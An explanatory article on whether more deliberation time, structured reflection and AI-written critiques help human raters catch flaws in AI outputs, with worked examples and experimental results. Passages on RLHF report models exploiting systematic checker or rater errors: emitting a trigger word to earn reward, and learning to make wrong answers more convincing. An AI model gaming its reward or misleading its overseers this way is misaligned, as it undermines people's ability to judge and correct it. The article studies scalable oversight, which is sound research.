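# Deliberation time and AI-generated critiques as aids to human raters

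## What raters judge and how time or a critique can change the verdict

Deliberation time and AI-generated critiques are two aids for people who rate the outputs of AI systems. A rater is anyone who judges an output, whether to train a model, evaluate one, or decide if a piece of work is fit for use. Raters sometimes miss errors because they read too fast or do not know the subject well. More time, or a procedure that makes them reason before answering, helps with haste but less with missing knowledge. A critique, which is a written comment that names a specific flaw in the output, can help with both if it is correct. Language models can now write critiques, and a model trained or prompted to do so is called a critic model.

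### From a verdict to a training signal

Much of the interest in these aids comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of those people, score highly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide the method into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, and the developers fit a second model to these choices. This reward model scores answers in place of the raters from then on. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to its first-stage version.

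The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. The formula doesn't account for whether y is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore treats preference data as a proxy for what people want but cannot write down as a formula. If raters prefer a wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it highly.

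The harm from a missed error depends on whether the error follows a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, calls a grading error random if it is unrelated to the prompt and the answer once we know whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, while one who prefers a fluent wrong answer makes a systematic one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this preference as a common fault in preference data. Fatigue could cause either kind of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that if many raters work under the same strain, their lapses may be biased in the same direction and survive a majority vote.

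Random labeling errors mostly waste data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted a share of the labels used to train reward models. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, the reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of such models. With half corrupted, it scored 0.757. The score dropped to 0.532, close to chance, only when all the labels were random.

A model in training can exploit systematic errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal sums with a deliberately faulty automatic checker. When the checker flipped verdicts at random, training slowed down but ended with similar accuracy. When it approved any answer that contained a chosen word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi give the figures as 85.6% correct answers with a sound checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly",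 and 0.6% when it was "python". In the last case, the model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, because a trigger that is rare at first can become common once the model is rewarded for it.

That experiment used a checker rather than people, so it applies to human raters only by analogy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss human raters directly in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, arguing that training on human approval favours outputs that look correct to the judges, so the remaining errors will cluster where reviewers are least likely to catch them. In experiments, RLHF has already made wrong answers more convincing to human raters. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors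 in scalable oversight* explains in formal terms that repeated sampling can correct for noise in human answers, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, a safe procedure has to use different questions.

### A file check that looks right

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an easily missed error in code written by ChatGPT. The task asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function converts the requested path to its absolute form and raises an error unless the result starts with the string "/safedir".

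The function looks correct and even careful at a glance, but it has two flaws. Converting the path to absolute form resolves any ".." steps, so the function turns "/safedir/../etc/passwd", probably the first attack a programmer would think of, into "/etc/passwd" and refuses it. But it accepts "/safedir_backup/keys.txt", which also starts with "/safedir" but is in a different directory. Symbolic links, files that point to another location, can also get past the check, because a link inside "/safedir" can lead anywhere on the disk and the conversion does not follow it. A critic model that McAleese and colleagues trained flagged both flaws in one sentence: users could get past the check with such links "or by naming directories similarly".

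The same rater could give this function different verdicts under different conditions. A rater who approves it immediately is judging by how the code looks, since it has a check, mentions the right directory, and ends in an error message. With ten more minutes, the rater might try some paths and might or might not think of a neighbouring directory with a longer name. Structured reflection, such as an instruction to write down one input that could break the code before giving a verdict, directs that time at the problem. In all these cases, the rater works with what they already know or can look up. A critique adds an outside claim, and the rater's job changes from searching to deciding whether the claim is true.

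Raters can still reach the wrong verdict after careful thought. Human judges often cannot tell whether or how code will run just from reading it, as UK AISI points out, and more reading time does not change that. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each example. Some still lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library.

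If raters approve the "/safedir" function on sight, they will make the same mistake with other functions that check a path by its first characters. A reward model that learns from these raters will give the pattern a high score, so training won't encourage the language model to write the longer, safer check.

### Hits, false alarms and the source of the right answer

An experimenter has to count more than one kind of mistake to find out whether an aid works. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs, or of known flaws, that the rater catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater marks as flawed. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct. When every output gets a single verdict, it equals 1 minus the hit rate. Gupta and Joshi, like most people who work on automatic checkers, use "false positive" to mean a false approval,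 but in bug detection it usually means a false alarm.

Hit rates and false alarm rates come from signal detection theory, which the forum post *Can we trust the judge* proposes using to model human judges of AI systems. Both rates are needed because a rater who marks everything as flawed has a hit rate of 100%. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, three of the five tasks contained synthetic errors and two contained none. The experimenters could therefore distinguish people who missed an error from people who rejected good work, which would have been impossible if every task had contained errors.

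Each of these rates requires a gold label, the verdict that the experimenter treats as correct when scoring the raters. Gold labels come from several sources, and the choice of source affects what a study can establish.

A planted error is a flaw that someone deliberately puts into an output, so the experimenter can check whether a rater found that flaw rather than just any fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write misleading summaries, each with a critique that should expose it. Without these summaries and critiques, they could not have distinguished a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one.

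Planted errors cannot establish how well raters catch the mistakes that models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder for people to spot, and on average more severe, than the natural bugs in their sample. But the natural sample was biased, since it contained only bugs that a rater had already caught. The hit rate also depends on which errors someone chooses to plant, as well as on the raters' skill. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos and detected 29% of planted two-point mistakes, 41% of three-point mistakes and 55% of four-point mistakes. Planting alone also does not yield a reliable false alarm rate, because an output with no planted flaw may still contain a natural one.

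Experts without a time limit can judge natural outputs, including the sound ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot. They would treat the expert's verdict as the truth and measure how much closer an aid brings the non-expert to it. This method measures agreement with the best judgment available, so it fails where the experts are unsure or share a blind spot. Existing reference answers also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a public set of step-by-step verdicts on mathematical solutions, and in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a common programming test. The experts also have to work without the critique being tested, because otherwise its mistakes can enter their verdicts and count as correct.

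A majority vote among ordinary raters is the cheapest source of reference verdicts, and it establishes the prevailing opinion. It reduces independent errors as long as each rater is right more often than not. If five raters each independently miss a certain flaw 20% of the time, the majority misses it about 6% of the time. But if each misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it 68% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. If all five miss it for the same reason, voting changes nothing. A rater who spotted the hole in the "/safedir" function after four colleagues had approved it would be recorded as having raised a false alarm.

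The comparison group matters as much as the gold label. A rater who gets a critique may also spend longer on the output, so a difference between assisted and unassisted raters can come from the extra time rather than the critique. To separate the two effects, an experiment can use a time-matched control, a comparison group that gets no critique but as much time as the assisted group uses. Comparing recorded times afterwards is a weaker substitute. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and report that assistance did not appreciably change how long raters took, so extra time is an unlikely explanation of their results. But their experiment does not show what the unassisted raters would have found if they had had to keep looking.

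### Why a named flaw is easier to check than to find

The main argument for critiques is that people can check a flaw someone has pointed out more easily than they can find it themselves. To find the hole in the file check, a rater has to search through the ways a path can be misleading, but a rater who is given "/safedir_backup/keys.txt" only has to put it into the condition and see that it passes. RLHF already relies on a similar asymmetry, since people can usually judge an answer faster than they can write a good one.

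Saunders and colleagues compare this with a distinction in the theory of computation. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP contains those for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone knows a fast way to find one. One of their test tasks is a standard example of an NP problem. The model receives a logical formula made up of many short clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but verifying one means going through all the clauses. A critique of a wrong answer names one clause that fails, and checking the critique requires looking up the values of only three variables.

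In the analogy, people who can only demonstrate answers can teach a model to solve problems in P, and people who verify answers can teach it to solve problems in NP. People who verify with the help of a trained critic can go one level further, to problems that ask whether there is an answer to which nobody can raise a recognisable objection. That condition also shows why critiques help less with approving an output than with rejecting one. One confirmed flaw is enough to reject an output, but to approve it, the rater has to believe it has no flaws, and a critic's failure to find any supports that belief only to the extent that the critic is good at finding them.

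The argument holds only if the rater can follow the critique. Someone who has never heard of symbolic links can confirm the half of the "/safedir" critique about similar names but has to take the other half on trust. This condition is harder to meet when a critique is false. If a programmer has repaired the function and a critic now objects that "/safedir/../etc/passwd" would still get through, the critic is claiming a flaw that isn't there, or a spurious flaw. To see this, the rater must know what the conversion to absolute form does or run the code. A true critique often comes with an example that proves it, but when a critique is false, the rater has to work out why no such example exists, which can take as much expertise as the original search for flaws.

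A critique cannot capture every flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a bad answer but be unable to explain what is wrong with it, much as people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to say how. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread over many parts of an answer, and that some tasks are so complex that even an expert with a model's help may not be able to evaluate the result. Bowkis and colleagues expect that future research by AI systems may rest on concepts that no human reviewer can follow, in which case checking a reported flaw would be no easier than finding it.

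### A worked model of an assisted rater

A small model shows how these effects combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Let a share p of the outputs be flawed. Without help, the rater has hit rate h and false alarm rate f, and the share of correct verdicts is

accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)·(1 − f).

A critic now looks at each output before the rater does. It flags a true flaw in a share r of the flawed outputs and a spurious flaw in a share s of the sound ones. The rater accepts true flags at rate a and spurious flags at rate b. Where the critic has missed a flaw, the rater still catches it at rate u. On sound outputs without a flag, the rater's false alarm rate stays at f. Then

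assisted hit rate = r·a + (1 − r)·u

assisted false alarm rate = s·b + (1 − s)·f.

In this example, p = 0.30, h = 0.40, f = 0.10, r = 0.60, s = 0.25 and a = 0.85. Without the critic, accuracy is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 75%. The critic raises the hit rate to 0.67 and the false alarm rate to 0.125 for a careful rater who accepts one in five spurious flags (b = 0.20) and checks unflagged outputs as thoroughly as before (u = 0.40). The table applies these rates to 2,000 outputs, 600 of them flawed, and adds two raters who use the same critic less well.

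| Rater | Flaws caught (of 600) | Sound outputs marked as flawed (of 1,400) | Wrong verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 240 | 140 | 500 | 75.0% |
| Careful (b = 0.20, u = 0.40) | 402 | 175 | 373 | 81.4% |
| Anchored (b = 0.20, u = 0.20) | 354 | 175 | 421 | 79.0% |
| Credulous (b = 0.60, u = 0.40) | 402 | 315 | 513 | 74.4% |

The careful rater and the credulous rater each catch 402 flaws, compared with 240 for a rater without a critic. Counting only flaws found would show the same large improvement for both. But the credulous rater makes more wrong verdicts overall than the rater without a critic, because they also mark 175 more sound outputs as flawed.

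Accepting an assistant's wrong claims is over-reliance, and rejecting its correct ones is under-reliance, which would be a low value of a in the model. Both make the assisted person perform worse, a long-held view in the literature reviewed in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). High values of b are plausible. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two candidate answers to 122 difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI model was right but did not improve significantly where it was wrong, and they adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

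Anchoring is the influence of an earlier suggestion on a later judgment, including on where the rater looks. Here it halves the rate at which the anchored rater catches flaws that the critic missed. Overall accuracy falls by less than two and a half points, but the false approval rate for these flaws rises from 60% to 80%. If the verdicts go into training, a model could learn to produce these flaws. McAleese and colleagues raise this possibility about their own critics, which may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that degrade RLHF.

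How much a critic helps also depends on how common flaws are. If p is the share of outputs that are flawed, the change in accuracy is p times the rise in the hit rate, minus (1 − p) times the rise in the false alarm rate. With the numbers above, the careful rater gains when more than about 8% of outputs are flawed, and the credulous rater gains only when more than about 32% are. On a test set of only flawed outputs, both raters score very well and can't be told apart.

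Accuracy treats a false approval and a false alarm as equally bad, which may suit a company deciding what code to release but not one training a model. For automatic checkers with random errors, Gupta and Joshi show that the training signal scales with the hit rate (1 minus the false approval rate) minus the false alarm rate. By that measure the unassisted rater scores 0.30, the credulous rater 0.445 and the careful one 0.545, so even the credulous rater would be better for training than the unassisted one. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also supports this. It found that when models grade their own answers, wrongly rewarding bad answers does much more damage than wrongly rejecting good ones at equal total noise. Whether this holds for people with critics depends on which spurious flaws they accept. Training can tolerate many that occur at random, but if a critic always objects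 to the same harmless habit, the model will learn to avoid it.

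## Experiments on rating time and structured reflection

More time is the simplest aid to give a rater. To test fairly whether it helps, researchers need to give comparable raters the same items under at least two time limits, but many studies set only one. For instance, the experiments in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing allowed raters three minutes for a reading task and ten for a programming task. They measure how well people judge within those limits and cannot show how another half hour would have changed the raters' judgments.

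Much of the evidence on time, and on the steps people take before answering, comes from tasks related to rating. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* uses synthetic errors in AI-assisted writing, which makes it fairly close to the rater's job. In the other experiments, people answered questions about a text, predicted school results, solved puzzles or diagnosed patients, so those results apply to raters of language-model outputs only by analogy.

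### Forty-five seconds or no limit

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to compose multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they tested each one on five crowd workers under time pressure. These workers could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked. They then saw the text for 40 seconds, long enough for a keyword search, and had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Other tests had workers from the same pool read whole texts with no time limit and answer all 20 questions about each, which took 50 to 60 minutes per text.

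Workers under the time limit got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Without the limit, individual workers agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time. This slightly overstates their accuracy, because the gold label was a majority vote that included their own votes. As a separate check, three new people answered each of 367 questions, and their majority answer was right on 93.5%.

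The gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary questions, because the writers earned a bonus for each sound question that most of the hurried workers got wrong. Time also wasn't the only limit on the hurried workers' accuracy, which rose from 39.5% in the first round of the project to 58.4% in the last, though they still had 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the workers had found better ways to search.

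The payments allow a rough comparison of cost. Workers earned $2.25 plus an average bonus of $1.03 for ten hurried answers, or 33 cents an answer. For 20 unhurried answers they earned $6.50 plus an average bonus of $8.13, or 73 cents an answer, which also covered three further questions about the quality of each item. Buying more hurried answers would not have made up for their lower accuracy. Five of them cost $1.64, more than twice as much as one unhurried answer, and on half the questions in the finished data set most of the five were wrong. The unhurried answers were this cheap only because workers answered 20 questions after one reading, and a rater who has to read a long document to judge a single output costs far more.

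Time helped these readers because everything they needed was in the text. *GPQA* (2023), by Rein, Hou and colleagues, tests people on questions that require outside knowledge. Specialists wrote its 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, scored 34%, where guessing would again give 25%. The study did not vary the time, so they may have done worse with five minutes. But even with half an hour and a search engine, they scored far below the specialists. Similarly, the code reviewers took a median of about fifty minutes per example and still missed bugs.

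### Time to disagree with an assistant

Raters who see a suggested verdict need time to question it as well as time to read. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 47 crowd workers who predicted whether school students would pass or fail a course. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and the prediction of a simple statistical model. They practised on 15 students with feedback, and the experimenters told them that the model was 85% accurate, which overstated its performance. They then judged 36 more students in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on until the time was up. In eight of the 36 cases, the experimenters had reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where the workers had a fair chance of noticing the error.

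The workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when given 10 seconds and 67% when given 25. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per second, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the model about one time in ten whatever the time limit, so extra time did not make them more suspicious of the model in general. But the published accuracy figures imply that the model was wrong in seven of those 28 cases, and there is no sign that extra time helped the workers with these natural errors. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the workers had no more knowledge than the model in such cases.

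They describe the pull of a suggestion with a modified form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence. In their model, the worker's odds of "pass" against "fail" are

odds = E^α · M^β · P^γ.

Here E is how strongly the facts about the student favour "pass", M is how strongly the model's prediction favours it, and P is the odds before seeing either. For a rational judge all three exponents are 1. Anchoring raises β, which gives the prediction too much weight. Suppose the facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1, the prediction favours "pass" by 2 to 1, and the prior odds are even. With β = 1 the worker answers "fail", at odds of 3 to 2. With β = 2 the prediction counts as 4 to 1, and the worker answers "pass". If time works by bringing β back towards 1, it can correct this answer. It can't help a worker who doesn't know what the facts imply, because for that worker E is 1 and the answer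 follows the prediction at any positive β.

People may also stop thinking before their time runs out. According to the theory that Rastogi and colleagues draw on, moving away from a first suggestion takes effort, and people stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. Only 15 of the 47 workers said they frequently used all the time they had.

A second experiment, with 479 workers, gave more time to the cases where it was expected to help most. Doubting a model that is probably right mostly leads to mistakes, so one group got 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds otherwise. Another group got about 17.5 seconds for every case. The extra time barely helped in cases where the model was wrong and its confidence was low, which best test this approach. Workers who saw the wrong prediction got 37.5% of these cases right with 25 seconds and 36.4% with about 17.5 seconds,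 while workers who had 25 seconds and never saw a prediction got 61.8% right.

Another group was also told whether the model's confidence was low or high, and the group's accuracy on these cases rose to 43.8%. No group had this information without the special timing, so the information alone may explain the gain. Over all cases, every group's accuracy was between 61% and 62%. The timing also seems to have had a side effect. Workers who got long pauses only on low-confidence cases, without being told why, agreed less often with the model's confident predictions, perhaps because they came to underestimate the model.

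In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules, so all the necessary knowledge was on the screen. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. To create time pressure, the team gave about half the participants a timer that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle but did not cut them off. Participants scored 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for an inferior one. The team measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted.

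| Advice | Timer | Mean score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Participants who saw the advice at once became much more credulous under the timer, but their score fell by only 0.03 because the advice was usually good. At the study's typical pay of $11.35 an hour, the timer cut the cost of a puzzle from about 24 cents to 13 cents. An employer who tracked speed and accuracy would consider that a good trade, although the loss in accuracy comes from the cases where the assistant is wrong.

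In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown immediately was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was probably small because people who had worked against the clock kept up the pace after it disappeared. Removing a deadline may therefore not restore careful work within the same session. In both experiments, people who over-relied on advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second.

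### Deciding, waiting or asking before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes the person reason. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in hospitals are examples. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 crowd workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. The advice came from a simulated AI that misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

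In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. One of the three forcing designs made people click to ask for the suggestion, another made them decide on their own before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The forcing designs reduced the damage from bad AI advice but didn't remove it. On meals where the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with the forcing designs, and 49% with no AI. Across all meals, accuracy was nearly the same with the ordinary designs (56%) and the forcing designs (57%).

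Forcing improved people's accuracy where the AI was wrong but not overall, so those averages imply that their accuracy fell where the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. In the terms used for raters, the false alarm rate rose by about 5 points, while the hit rate, here the share of wrong suggestions that people did not follow, rose from 36% to 52%. By Gupta and Joshi's measure, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, the forced judgments would make better training data even though they are no more accurate overall.

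Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so it is hard to tell why they worked. They suspected that people who wait form their own guess and then check the explanation against it. If so, half a minute before the AI's advice appears may help more than half a minute after. This would fit the weak effect of extra seconds in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, where workers saw the prediction from the start. But the tasks differ, and neither experiment compared time before the advice with equal time after it.

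The order of steps matters most when people are in a hurry. Without a timer, Swaroop and colleagues found no significant difference in over-reliance between people who saw the AI's advice at once and people who saw it after giving a first answer. With a timer, over-reliance was 59% when the advice came at once and 44% when it came after a first answer, and deciding first added 14 seconds per puzzle, or about four cents. Earlier research they review found that people who have already answered usually rely less on the AI when they have little time to revise. A person who stops thinking early keeps whichever answer came first, so asking for the person's own answer first makes hurrying less risky, but it can also make good advice easier to ignore.

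In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing was more helpful to participants who enjoy mental effort than to those who enjoy it less. On meals where the AI was wrong, it raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best substitute from 2% to 11% in the first group. In the second group the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance, though both groups got better at picking the ingredient. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. Raters' opinions of an interface are therefore a poor guide to how well it protects them from the AI's mistakes.

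### Guided reflection and the instruction to slow down

Medical researchers have long disagreed about why doctors misdiagnose. A common explanation, according to *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, is that fast reasoning introduces biases that slower reasoning would prevent. Others blame gaps in knowledge, which slowing down would not fill.

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested whether advice to slow down makes diagnoses more accurate. The participants were second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. The researchers told one group to be careful, thorough and reflective with written cases, and the other to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group took 30% longer per case but was no more accurate.

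Mamede and her colleagues obtained a better result with structured reflection. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), they studied availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely a diagnosis is because it comes to mind easily. The participants were 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents, according to HealthDay, a health news service. When new cases resembled ones they had recently seen, the second-year residents made the errors expected from this bias. The residents then reflected on the cases, reanalysing the findings in a set structure. The researchers concluded that this tended to counter the bias and improved accuracy in both groups.

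The two results are compatible if the extra minutes matter less than how people use them. Someone who tries to be thorough can spend the time rereading the case and growing more confident in the first diagnosis. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) describes guided reflection as making people come up with alternative diagnoses and look for evidence for and against them. That brings in findings the first diagnosis did not explain. Having to write down an input that could break the "/safedir" function would similarly make a code rater look beyond a first impression.

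Mamede and her colleagues' experiment cannot prove this account, because the residents who reflected also had a second look at the case and more time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by two physicians, Pauker and Wong, who objected that the researchers had not considered this extra time and that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical". Norman and colleagues' result makes it less likely that time alone explains the gain, but they used different cases and residents. A control group given an equally long second look without the procedure would show whether the procedure itself helps.

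Other trials of reflection have had mixed results. Lambe and colleagues had 186 medical students diagnose either by first impression or with a short or long form of guided reflection, and neither form improved accuracy. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes another of Mamede's experiments, in which conscious deliberation helped residents with complex cases but made students less accurate. Students may know too little to benefit. Listing alternatives helps only if the right answer is among them, and a person who cannot rule out the wrong ones may abandon a correct first guess.

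Who decides when to reflect also seems to matter. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors: Taking a Second Look is Not Enough*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) note that reflection under an experimenter's control has helped people detect and correct errors in some situations. They studied what happens when doctors choose for themselves which diagnoses to revisit. These doctors have to suspect an error before they can correct it, and so does a rater who feels sure of a wrong verdict.

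Biases of this kind are easy to produce. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. Their accuracy was 0.56 on cases that superficially resembled the disease and 0.70 on comparable cases that did not. According to a 2017 review by Norman, Monteiro and colleagues, it is less certain how often such biases cause errors in ordinary practice. The review represents both research groups, since Mamede was a co-author. The reviewers conclude that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits.

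Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried this second approach with 91 residents in Brazil. The residents compared the diseases that can cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. Later, they saw a case of one disease and then a similar-looking case of another. Those who had not studied the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely to mistake the second disease for the first. Code raters could similarly study several faulty path checks side by side before they start work, and the time this takes would be spread over all their later ratings.

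Reflection does not seem to become a habit easily, even with practice. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents learned the procedure from examples and explained it on video. One to three weeks later they diagnosed new cases without a reminder, and they were neither slower nor more accurate than residents who had only practised diagnosing. They may already have been reflecting on these cases, which were deliberately difficult. If they were not, a company that wants its raters to look for evidence against their first verdict will probably have to build that step into the rating form.

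## Controlled tests of model-written critiques on summaries

Unlike structured reflection, which tells raters how to search for errors, a critique points out possible errors for them. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test of whether a language model could do this searching for people. The task was topic-based summarisation, in which a writer answers a question about one aspect of a text, such as what a story reveals about a character, in up to a paragraph. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news.

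### Eight critiques for each summary

The raters were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned a large language model to write summaries and to imitate about 15,000 critiques written by contractors from the same pool. They also trained the model on about 42,000 human judgments to predict whether a critique was valid and helpful, and used the predicted probability as a helpfulness score.

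Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one that a contractor had written honestly, and one in which the same contractor had planted an error. The contractors aimed for serious errors that readers would take a long time to spot, such as contradicting an obscure part of the text or omitting an important detail. Each summary went to two raters, only one of whom got help, so each question had six raters. None of them had seen the text before.

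All raters had to write as many different critiques as they could and rate the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit. Their instructions were to read only as much of the text as they needed, but to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. Raters with help also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, in order of helpfulness score. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it. The model had to write critiques even for a perfect summary, so these raters also had to decide which ones to ignore.

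### More flaws, or lower standards?

Raters criticised 54% of the model's summaries without help and 78% with help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, but assisted raters also recorded more critical flaws and factual errors. They took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those.

A rater who copied every critique would also produce a longer list and give a lower rating, even for a flawless summary. The experiment therefore needed the planted errors, each with a critique that the team took to be valid. The contractors who had planted the errors checked whether the other raters had found them and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

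| Summaries with a planted error | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques the contractor had not anticipated, per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two thirds, more than the 50% that Saunders and colleagues give in their introduction. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) also gives a figure of 50%, but for the number of flaws raters found in the model's own summaries. If the ± figures are standard errors and the two groups are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is wide, from about 4 to 32 percentage points. The gain in unanticipated critiques is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

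The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the raters do not seem to have lowered their standards. But they listed more critiques with help, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. One invalid critique can be enough to cause a false alarm on a sound summary. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because it had no set of summaries known to be sound. False alarms may account for some of the rise from 54% to 78% on the model's summaries.

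One of the published examples shows both effects. The question was about the character of Andrew Birkin, the brother of the singer Jane Birkin, and the planted error was that people called him reckless "before he moved into a silver bus". The rater without help wrote only that the summary got some details wrong, and rated it 5. The rater with help copied the model's critique that the text doesn't mention him moving into a silver bus, and gave a 3. But the same rater also accepted the model's critique that the last sentence, about Birkin's generosity, was irrelevant. That critique had a helpfulness score of just 0.10, and generosity is surely part of his character.

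In another example, a summary listed some duties of the Isle of Man Treasury without mentioning that it has many more. Neither rater noticed this omission. The rater with help accepted an objection, which had a score of 0.04, to the details about one of the Treasury's divisions. This is consistent with anchoring, but a single pair of raters cannot show that the critique distracted anyone.

### Six minutes with or without help

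In the main experiment, raters who were shown model-written critiques took slightly longer because they had more to write. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work, and the difference in time disappeared when Saunders and colleagues controlled for the number of critiques. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the help changes how many critiques a rater finds. A rater who finds three flaws without help may be unusually thorough or have an unusually bad summary.

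An earlier round of the project gives a clearer picture, because the team varied the amount of help and reported the average times.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
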